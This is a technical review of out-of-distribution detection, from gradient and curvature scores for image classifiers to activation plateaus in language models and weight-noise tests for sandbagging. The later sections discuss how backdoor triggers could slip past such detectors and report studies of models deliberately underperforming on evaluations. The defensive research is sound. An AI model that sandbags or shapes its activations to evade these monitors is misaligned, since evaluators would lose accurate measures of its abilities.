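Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, questioned whether the gradient matters. With C classes, GradNorm's score simplifies to

(sum of the absolute values of the features) × Σₖ |1/C − pₖ|

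so anyone can compute it from an ordinary prediction. The second factor alone did better than the whole score on six small tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.935 against 0.906. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, GradNorm scored 0.864, but replacing the second factor with a different function of the outputs raised this to 0.879.

Igoe and colleagues also tested Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), the trace of the loss Hessian with respect to the logits. It averaged 0.933 on the small tasks and 0.799 on ImageNet. The largest class probability, the simplest score, got 0.932 and 0.792, so logit curvature added very little to the model's confidence as a score.

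### What the training data leave undetermined

Weight curvature can provide information that confidence doesn't. Training ends with one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the data about as well. The data determine the weights in directions where moving them raises the training loss steeply, and leave them undetermined where the loss stays flat. The Laplace approximation represents this as a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones. An input is suspicious if sets of weights that are plausible under this Gaussian give different predictions for it.

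Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, made this practical with a detector called SCOD. In place of the Hessian, it uses the Fisher matrix, a close approximation in trained networks that needs only first derivatives. For an input x,

F(x) = Jᵀ F_out J

where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, and F_out describes how much the predicted distribution changes when the outputs change. For a classifier, F_out is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with the class probabilities on its diagonal. SCOD works as follows:

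1. Compute F(x) for each training input, in factored form.
2. Compress these matrices with random projections and add them up in a single pass over the data. (This is the "sketching" of the title.)
3. Extract the k directions with the largest eigenvalues, which are the ones that the training data determine best.
4. For a new input, compute F(x) with one backward pass per output.
5. Score the input by how much its predicted distribution should change, on average, across plausible weights.

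With M training inputs and an assumed spread ε for the weights before training, the score is

trace(F(x)Σ), where Σ = ½(M·F_train + I/(2ε²))⁻¹

Here F_train is the average Fisher matrix over the training data and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with unit variance, and all 100 of its training inputs are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the data contain no information about w₂. With ε = 1, a new input of (1, 0) scores 0.005, while (0, 1) scores 1. The gradients at these two inputs have the same length, so a detector that measured only gradient length could not distinguish them.

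SCOD did well on regression, where the model doesn't output a confidence score. For a network trained to rate red wines, it detected white wines with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.870 for an ensemble of five separately trained networks. For another network, which estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from a wing-mounted camera, SCOD detected changes in weather and time of day with an AUROC of 0.995. It took 18 milliseconds per image, versus about 2 for an ordinary prediction.

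Image classification was harder. On CIFAR-10, SCOD's AUROC was above 0.9 but lower than that of the entropy of the class probabilities. SCOD improved when Sharma and colleagues used only the last 15% of the layers. They suspect that early layers learn generic features that suit most photographs. The sketch may also have been too coarse, since it kept 12 directions for a network with 7 million weights. The best choice of layers depended on the OOD data, which a defender wouldn't know in advance.

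SCOD also needs the training data, or at least a good sample. (Research on mechanistic anomalies has a related idea, that anomalies may depend on weight directions that are flat on trusted data.)

### Weight curvature on unfamiliar inputs

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether the loss is more curved on OOD inputs. They estimated the Hessian of each dataset's average loss with respect to the weights. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD data were photographs of similar objects, and the far-OOD data were digits, textures and scenery. The table gives the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

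| Network trained on | Familiar | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset) | 549 | 942 | 1,148 |
| ImageNet-1K | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

The far-OOD average for ImageNet-200 excludes iNaturalist, one of the three datasets, and including it raises the average to 1,627. The eigenvalue increases much less from familiar to far-OOD inputs on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where it is 17 times as large for far-OOD inputs. The near and far groups for ImageNet are also based on how hard each dataset is to detect, so some of the difference between those two columns may result from how the groups were defined.

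A loss normally requires a correct label, and an OOD input has none. Park and colleagues do not say which label they used for these measurements. To see whether it matters, write the usual classification loss for label y as

L = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − z_y

The label appears only in the last term. In a ReLU network, z_y is linear in any single weight (apart from kinks), so its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero. The trace of the weight Hessian therefore doesn't depend on the label. The off-diagonal entries do, because z_y contains products of weights from different layers, and these entries affect the largest eigenvalue. In the one-feature network above, at x = 1, the Hessian for the two weights has a trace of 0.84 with either label, but its largest eigenvalue is 0.79 if the label matches the prediction and 1.42 if it doesn't.

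If Park and colleagues gave the OOD inputs arbitrary labels, those labels could account for some of the rise in the largest eigenvalue. The trace does not have this problem, and it also rose on ImageNet-1K, from 26,834 for familiar data to 46,543 for near-OOD and 61,296 for far-OOD. So the basic finding looks sound for these networks. *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM* (2025) provides some separate support from electron microscopy. The weight Hessian's eigenvalues tended to have the most similar distributions on two datasets when the network generalized well from one to the other.

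### FOLD and the feature Hessian

Estimating a weight Hessian for every incoming input would be slow, so Park and colleagues built their detector, FOLD, on the final features instead. Its loss is log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), which has no label. The first derivatives of this loss with respect to the logits are the class probabilities p, and the second derivatives form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. The last layer computes z = Wh + b, which is linear in the features h. By the chain rule, the feature Hessian is

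H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

FOLD scores an input by the trace of this matrix, and a high score suggests that the input is OOD. If wᵢ is the row of W for class i, the trace is

Σᵢ pᵢ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ‖²

This is the variance of the class weight vectors when we draw classes with probabilities p. It needs no backward pass. With two classes, it simplifies to p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖², so an undecided prediction with p = 0.5 scores about 25 times as high as a confident one with p = 0.99.

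With more classes, the feature Hessian's trace also depends on which classes the model splits its probability between. Suppose the squared distance between the weight vectors is 1 for "cat" and "dog" but 4 for "cat" and "truck". The trace is then 0.25 for an even split between cat and dog and 1 for an even split between cat and truck, while the logit Hessian's trace is 0.5 for both. On CIFAR-10 both versions had an AUROC of 0.925, but on ImageNet-200 the feature Hessian had 0.887 and the logit Hessian 0.864.

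### Feature normalization

Longer feature vectors usually produce larger gaps between logits, and therefore more confident predictions and lower curvature. FOLD reduces this effect by dividing the features by a power of their length before computing the probabilities:

h̃ = h / ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1

Take two inputs whose features point in the same direction, with lengths of 5 and 10 and logit gaps of 2.5 and 5. Without normalization, the first scores about 11 times as high as the second. With α = 0.2, it scores about 3 times as high, and with α = 1 the scores are equal. (This ignores the last layer's constant terms.)

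The best value of α was about 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, full normalization reduced FOLD's AUROC from 0.878 to 0.622, apparently because the length of the features carries useful information there.

Park and colleagues combine their method with ReAct, an older technique that caps unusually large activations, and call the result FOLD-R. They report that FOLD-R raises AUROC by 1.63 percentage points and lowers FPR95 by 2.30 points, each compared with the best earlier method on that measure. Both figures are averages over the four benchmarks, and FPR95 is computed with familiar inputs as the positive class.

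| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.844 | 48.7% |
| ODIN | 0.841 | 56.2% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.862 | 43.2% |
| ViM (logits plus unusual feature directions) | 0.855 | 42.4% |
| ReAct | 0.863 | 47.7% |
| FOLD | 0.872 | 42.4% |
| FOLD-R | 0.879 | 40.1% |
| AUTOFOLD | 0.862 | 43.7% |

FOLD alone gained 0.92 points of AUROC over ReAct and only matched ViM on FPR95. It also used a separate set of OOD images to choose α. AUTOFOLD chooses α without OOD images. It takes familiar images, removes the logit of the correct class, and picks the α that best separates the altered predictions from the originals. Its results were no better than those of the best older detectors.

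Most of FOLD's advantage over plain confidence seems to come from normalization. Without it, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.897 for FOLD and 0.898 for the largest class probability. With the best normalization for each, the AUROCs were 0.925 and 0.920. On ImageNet-200, the normalized AUROCs were 0.887 and 0.883. Curvature may still be worth using, since it takes almost no extra compute, but a defender would get most of the benefit by normalizing the features and using the largest class probability.

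### Confident mistakes

Without normalization, FOLD's score depends on the input only through the class probabilities. If the model confidently classifies an unfamiliar animal as a dog, the feature curvature is low and FOLD does not flag the input. Normalization helps only if the animal's feature vector is unusually long for its direction.

There is some reason to expect OOD inputs to produce uncertain predictions on average. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) finds that their features tend to lie closer to decision boundaries, where feature curvature is highest. Park and colleagues prove that the expected trace is larger for OOD data, but only for two Gaussian classes and under a similar assumption, that OOD inputs lie, on average, no farther from the decision boundary than familiar ones. If they lie farther away, the inequality reverses.

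FOLD performed worse than its average on difficult cases. On SSB-Hard, which contains photographs from classes similar to those in ImageNet-1K, its AUROC was 0.740. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, FOLD also accepted 73% of the SSB-Hard images as familiar.

Triggered inputs are likely to be even harder to detect, since the model is usually very confident about them. With two classes, a clean input at p = 0.95 scores 48 times as high as a triggered one at p = 0.999, so FOLD would rank the triggered input as more normal. A defender could flag unusually low scores instead, but many clean inputs also get confident predictions. The evaluations of SCOD and FOLD covered OOD inputs, not triggered ones.

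SCOD has the same weakness when it scores a classifier. Its Fisher matrix contains the factor F_out = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which approaches zero as one probability approaches 1, even if the training data constrain the weights poorly. In regression with a fixed variance, F_out is constant, so this problem doesn't arise.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confident mistakes are unavoidable in ReLU networks if inputs can be arbitrarily far from the training data. A ReLU network divides input space into a finite number of regions, and its logits are linear within each one. If we keep scaling up an input, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the input, so the probability of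 one class approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the region, which is almost always true in practice.

All three curvatures then approach zero, as in the column for x = 10 in the first table. The weight curvature first rises, because the features get larger, but the shrinking factor p(1 − p) eventually outweighs this. A detector that treats high curvature as suspicious would therefore consider the most extreme inputs the safest. (Low curvature alone does not imply an activation plateau, where small changes also have little effect on the rest of the network, because a steep linear function has no curvature either.)

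Hein and colleagues point out that ODIN can't catch these inputs either, since its first step makes the prediction even more confident. FOLD's full normalization would help, because it rescales all features to length 1, which stops the confidence from growing without limit. But with α = 0.2, features of length s have length s^0.8 after normalization, which still grows with s, and the curvature still vanishes.

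Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. It matters more for sensor readings or other inputs without fixed limits. But Hein and colleagues also produced confident predictions on noise images by searching for small changes that raised the confidence. To reduce this confidence, they trained networks on equal numbers of real and noise images. For each noise image, they searched nearby for the version with the most confident prediction and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes there. This lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets.

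Another training-time approach changes the optimizer. In *Sharpness-aware Fine-Tuning for OOD Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned networks with one that favors flat regions of the loss, and found that this widened the gap between the scores of familiar and OOD inputs. Someone who receives a finished model may not be able to retrain it in either way.

### Feature collapse

A network can also discard the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs before its final features, which researchers call feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as mapping OOD inputs to regions of feature space that belong to familiar data.

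Suppose a network distinguishes apples from bananas by color alone, so its only feature is h = x₁, where x₁ is color and x₂ is shape. A red fire engine has the same x₁ as a red apple but a very different x₂. Its features, class probabilities and FOLD score are identical to the apple's. Its distance from the training data in feature space is zero, so measuring that distance doesn't help detect it. The network's Jacobian with respect to x₂ is also zero, so small changes in shape don't affect the output and can't help either.

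Sensitivity to the first layer's weights can still reveal the difference. Suppose the first layer computes h = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ with v₂ = 0, and x₂ is zero for all the training fruit but large for the fire engine. The derivative of h with respect to v₂ is x₂, so the training data leave v₂ undetermined, while the prediction for the fire engine depends heavily on it. SCOD would flag the fire engine if it included the first layer and the model was not too confident. The version that uses only the last layers did better on CIFAR-10, but it could not flag the fire engine.

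### Training networks to preserve distances

A common response to feature collapse is to train the network so that inputs that are far apart have features that are far apart. The constraint for this is

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

with L₁ above zero. The right-hand side is the familiar Lipschitz bound. The left-hand side requires a minimum sensitivity and rules out collapse. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) lists two ways to impose the constraint during training: a penalty on the gradient, and spectral normalization, which limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) uses spectral normalization because it is simple and changes the network and its training very little.

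The argument for spectral normalization relies on residual connections. A residual block computes x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, it can cancel at most 80% of the distance between two inputs, so at least 20% remains. This lower bound shrinks quickly with depth, and after ten such blocks it is only 0.2¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth, of the original distance.

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, found a more basic problem. No network whose features have fewer dimensions than its input can satisfy the left-hand inequality for all pairs of inputs, and practical image classifiers nearly always reduce the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and 512 features, the Jacobian has at least 2,560 independent directions in which a small change leaves the features the same. Many tiny steps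 in such directions, with the Jacobian recomputed after each, can lead to a distant image with almost identical features. In practice, networks also often use spectral normalization with limits above 1, and then even the argument about single blocks fails.

Distance-preserving training still improves OOD detection in experiments, and Smith and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Under certain conditions, residual blocks preserve coarse differences between images, such as large areas of light and dark. These differences also survive when the network reduces resolution, but fine detail can be lost. If a network halves the resolution twice, its final feature map can represent only the lowest quarter of spatial frequencies. The proof requires coarse differences to dominate at every layer before the network reduces resolution, which they could not guarantee. An unfamiliar input that differs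 mainly in fine texture could therefore still collapse onto the features of familiar inputs.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the choice of distance is another difficulty. Spectral normalization preserves Euclidean distance between pixel values. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt by a few pixels can produce an image far from the original by this measure, even though it shows the same thing, while replacing a small object may produce one that is very close.

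*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) goes further and argues that the constraint can make collapse worse, citing a theorem that a function with a smaller Lipschitz constant stays closer to its mean. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because halving every feature halves both the Lipschitz constant and the spread of the features but leaves relative distances the same. A detector could therefore separate the inputs just as well.

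### Comparisons across models

The best detector also depends on how the network was trained. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on pairs of networks with similar accuracy. One network in each pair was pretrained on a large general dataset, and the other was trained only on the task. The table shows some of the detectors' average AUROCs for CIFAR-100.

| Detector | General training first | Task only |
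|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.842 | 0.837 |
| ODIN | 0.842 | 0.837 |
| Energy (the log-sum-exp of the logits) | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.922 | 0.839 |
| ReAct | 0.813 | 0.210 |

ODIN's scores matched those of the largest logit, so its input gradient made no measurable difference here. Detectors that measure distances between features did much better on the network with general training, but on the other network they had no advantage over confidence. ReAct had an AUROC of 0.210, so it usually ranked familiar images as more suspicious than unfamiliar ones. FOLD-R could have the same problem, because part of its improvement comes from ReAct. Park and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem on RegNet, an image network on which FOLD had an AUROC of 0.938 and FOLD-R had 0.894.

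Seleznova and colleagues did not test FOLD, SCOD or GradNorm. Their detector, GradPCA, uses an idea close to SCOD's and also needs the training data. It averages the weight gradients of the training images in each class, finds the directions these averages span, and measures what fraction of a new input's gradient lies along them. Because the score is a fraction, a small gradient alone does not make an input look normal. The default version also uses the gradient of the logits, which does not shrink as the class probabilities approach 0 or 1. GradPCA's average AUROC was 0.940 on the CIFAR-100 network with general training.

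## Perturbing a language model's activations and weights

Prompts are made of discrete tokens and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the language-model detectors in earlier sections hide tokens or attach whole requests. Someone who can run the model can make much smaller changes by altering its activations or weights.

### The residual stream and activation patching

A language model keeps a separate residual stream for each token. This is a running vector, with 768 entries in GPT-2 small. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer updates it in two steps:

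x ← x + attention(x)
x ← x + feed-forward(x)

Attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and the feed-forward block (or MLP) processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position.

To perturb the stream, an experimenter uses activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the vector at the last token after an early layer.
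2. Make a slightly changed copy.
3. Run the model again, putting the copy in place of the original.
4. Measure how far a late activation, or the next-token distribution, has moved from the first run.

Like the Jacobian lens, this method measures how a change in an early layer affects the end of the model, but the change can be too large for a derivative to approximate its effect well.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

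In *Interim research report* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions. The next-token distribution barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They called this an activation plateau, a region around an activation where small changes barely affect the rest of the network. They found no plateau when they started from random vectors instead of activations from real text.

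They also found that the model was more sensitive to changes toward another real activation than to changes in random directions. This result has held up less well than the first. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline for random directions, and Heimersheim later wrote that baseline effects might explain much of the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped what lies between two real activations. They took the vectors A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, and patched in mixtures of them:

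d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F is the rest of the model and α runs from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The output stayed close to the first prompt's output for a while, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. With prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost straight, which they take to mean that both activations are in the same region. (They divide each curve by its final value, so a straight line can represent a very small total change.)

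They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The curves were nearly straight before training and became sharper with more training and in larger models. The sharpening could come from new regions, sharper boundaries between existing ones, or both. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

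In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding these blocks' outputs fixed during the interpolation removed the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference. The Frobenius norm of the blocks' Jacobians peaked at the boundary, and each additional layer made the boundary sharper.

A simple function shows how layers can compound in this way. Suppose each layer moves a mixture from a fraction t of the way between A and B to a fraction 3t² − 2t³. Starting at 0.3, four layers give 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.005, so the difference from A almost vanishes. At the midpoint, each layer multiplies small differences by 1.5, so four layers multiply them by about 5. Larger models with sharper boundaries are therefore harder to judge from derivatives at real activations, because the derivative may be small even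 when a boundary is fairly close.

### Feature-specific error correction

One proposed explanation for plateaus is based on superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature adds a little noise to others. The model needs to suppress this noise while still responding to active features. It should therefore be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two features' directions.

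Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotate an activation a by an angle α toward a direction u, where u has length 1 and is at right angles to a:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

The rotation keeps the activation's length the same. For example, rotating (10, 0) by 30° toward (0, 1) gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10. The rotation is applied to the last token's activation at layer 2. The response is how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, taken as the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this response exceeds a threshold.

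For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. A single threshold had not worked because some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately. The angles therefore don't measure plateau width on a common scale, so a defender comparing inputs would need a different threshold.

If the two directions alone break the plateau at α₁ and α₂, the model for a mixture at angle φ between them is

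(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as the pure directions do, after adjusting for their individual sensitivities. With a higher p, the mixture needs a larger rotation. For example, if both pure directions break the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture breaks it at 30° when p = 2 and at 32° when p = 2.4, approaching 45° as p goes to infinity.

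They compared three kinds of candidate feature direction with three controls. Contrastive directions are average differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for the directions with the largest downstream effect. SAE directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into learned features. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

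| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions of greatest variance (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Averaged differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result also held in five other open models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Rotating the contrastive directions toward random ones steadily lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones. The exponents for real models may therefore be low because the candidate directions only approximate the model's features.

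The effect is consistent but small, about 2° in the example above, and it doesn't establish why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect a general robustness the model learned in training. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with a high p that did not behave like features.

None of this work involved backdoored models. If a backdoored model represents its trigger as a feature, the model should be sensitive to perturbations along that feature's direction, and a MELBO-style search starting from clean prompts might find it. But the search would also return many ordinary features, so a defender would have to check how each direction changes the model's behavior.

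### Activation curvature

The plateau-breaking angle reduces the response curve to one number. Activation curvature is the bend in that curve, or how fast the response's slope changes as the perturbation grows. For responses R measured at equal steps of size h,

curvature at α ≈ [R(α + h) − 2R(α) + R(α − h)] / h²

The expression in square brackets is the second difference. The table shows an invented series of responses with h = 10°.

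| Angle | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 30 | 70 | 85 | 88 |
| Second difference | – | 0 | 2 | 22 | 15 | −25 | −12 | – |

At 30° the second difference is 30 − 2 × 5 + 2 = 22, so the curvature is 0.22 per square degree. This is the largest positive value and marks the edge of the plateau. The curvature is negative where the curve levels off again. With a threshold of half the maximum response, the plateau-breaking angle is about 43.5°, well past the edge.

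Second differences are sensitive to measurement noise. If each response has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the error in the second difference has a standard deviation of about 4.9. Halving the step reduces the second differences of a smooth curve to about a quarter but leaves this error unchanged. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could smooth their curves by taking medians over 30 prompts, but a defender judging one prompt could only average over directions.

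Activation curvature describes the response to a finite change in an activation, unlike the weight and feature Hessians of the previous section. It also differs from the curvature of a prompt's path through the layers. *Curved Inference* (2025) treats the residual stream at successive layers as points on this path and measures how it bends with a three-point second difference. If three successive layers gave (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the second difference would be (0, 1). This calculation uses one ordinary run with no perturbation, so it doesn't measure how the model would respond to one.

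Some jailbreak detectors use such paths. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a prompt's nearest benign neighbors change from layer to layer. On Llama 2 7B, this detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts. The detector in *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) uses another kind of curvature, which it computes from the prompt without running the language model. Neither detector measures local sensitivity.

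### Could plateaus reveal a triggered input?

The argument for using plateaus is that a model learns to correct errors around the activations it normally produces. An unusual activation, caused by a trigger or unfamiliar text, might lie outside these regions and have a narrower plateau or none.

Experiments with artificial activations give this some support. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) perturbed 1,000 activations of each of several kinds in GPT-2 small. Real activations had flatter plateaus than both random activations and artificial ones built from SAE features, even when the artificial ones matched real ones in how common the features were and how similar their directions were.

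Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, come closest to testing a detector. They made artificial activations by drawing from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then tried to tell the two apart. The best signal was how much a layer lengthened the activation. Real activations usually grew moderately, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, a threshold on this change in length had an AUROC of 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B and 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B. At the last layers tested, the AUROC fell to 0.555, 0.742 and 0.478, respectively.

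The growth in length can be measured without a perturbation, so it is not a measure of local sensitivity. When Finlayson and colleagues measured how fast a single layer's output changed around an activation, the results were about the same for real and artificial activations. Sensitivity separated the two kinds when they moved from one activation to another and followed the effect through several layers. They found a sensitive barrier between pairs of real activations but usually not between pairs of artificial ones, and the barrier's height gave AUROCs between 0.938 and 0.996.

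A defender could look for such a barrier between an incoming prompt's activation and a trusted one. But the model computes a triggered prompt's activation from real text in the usual way, whereas the Gaussian activations did not come from any prompt. The barrier might well be there for triggered prompts too.

A detector that relies on plateaus could miss a well-trained backdoor if the backdoor has its own plateau. With the ramp function from the first section, the triggered input is farther from the ramp than the clean input, so a detector that looked for narrow plateaus would rate the triggered input as more normal.

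A backdoor may also send activations into a region that the model already uses. Finlayson and colleagues found two such regions in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for complying with requests and one for refusing them. Moving the activation at one token into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless question. Conversely, a trigger that switches off refusals could move activations into the ordinary compliance region. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studies language-switching triggers planted during pretraining, warns that if such backdoors use the model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for out-of-distribution activations will miss them.

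Neither argument seems to have been tested directly. No published study appears to compare plateau width or activation curvature on the same prompts with and without a working trigger, or to report a detection rate for unfamiliar text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) patches activations in a model with a known backdoor to locate the backdoor's mechanism. Restoring the residual stream had an effect when it came from a prompt with the real trigger, but not when the trigger was scrambled. This comparison helps show which activations carry the backdoor, but a defender would need to know the trigger to repeat it.

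The evidence is better for a related use, detecting made-up answers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds noise to a model's intermediate activations, samples several answers, and measures how much they vary. This worked better than random sampling alone. The result suggests that responses to activation noise contain useful information about individual inputs, but a backdoor's answer may vary very little, as with the image triggers that STRIP detects.

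### Weight noise as a test for sandbagging

Adding noise to a model's weights can help compare individual inputs, but researchers have also used it to test a whole model for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. A password-locked model is an artificial example of sandbagging that resembles a backdoored model. It performs badly unless the prompt contains a password, which acts as a trigger that restores its abilities.

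Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add Gaussian noise to the weights and run the evaluation again. They raise the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random seeds, and compute

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

Noise usually damages a model's performance. But a sandbagging model has both the ability to answer and some process that suppresses the right answer. If the noise disrupts the suppression before it damages the ability, accuracy rises. If a model gets 40% without noise and 60% with the best noise, the ratio of the second accuracy to the first is 1.5.

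The researchers tested models prompted to fail, password-locked models, and one model that had only read a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. The table shows some of the results. The normal version is the same model given a prompt to do well, the password, or a note saying it would be penalized for poor performance.

| Model and test | Type of sandbagging | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
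|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompted | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | Prompted | 1.055 | 1.521 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompted | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password-locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B, arithmetic problems | Password-locked | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large, arithmetic problems | Note about deployment | 1.075 | 1.515 |

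Across all the models and tests, the highest normal ratio was 1.143 and the lowest sandbagging ratio was 1.178, so a threshold of 1.16 would separate these averages. A classifier that used only the ratio was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training. Mistral Large's score on 30 problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the noisy runs, and its written reasoning in those runs no longer mentioned the note.

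Some of the large ratios are less informative than they look. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.286 is possible only if its accuracy without noise was below 10%, while random guessing on four-option questions gets 25%. Noise that only made the model guess at random would therefore more than double its score, and accuracy that far below chance is suspicious even without a noise test.

The ratio also uses the best of about 500 noisy runs, so luck pushes it above 1 even for a model that isn't sandbagging. Suppose harmless noise makes accuracy vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 100 independent runs would average about 75%, a ratio of 1.07. Without a normal model for comparison, it's hard to tell a small sandbagging effect from luck, though Tice and colleagues suggest that evaluators don't need one.

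### Later tests

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made the problem harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, and a second team, working blind, had to find the ones that were sandbagging. The second team classified one of the five correctly, and two after it was also allowed to train the models.

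The blind team did not use weight noise. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterward, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The ratio averaged 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) where it was performing normally. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.66, and the threshold of 1.16 that fits the earlier results would catch about 28% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 5% of the others.

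The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model's output probabilities, and Oak underperformed only on a computer-security test. Taylor and colleagues had seen ratios of around 2 in models prompted to sandbag, so the earlier success may depend partly on how the models were made to sandbag. Training alone doesn't explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues' password-locked models were also trained to underperform.

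Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored performance better than noise did. It brought both sandbagging models up to full performance on the demonstrated task, but it also raised one benign model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points. A higher score after noise or training may therefore mean only that the original evaluation didn't elicit an honest model's full ability.

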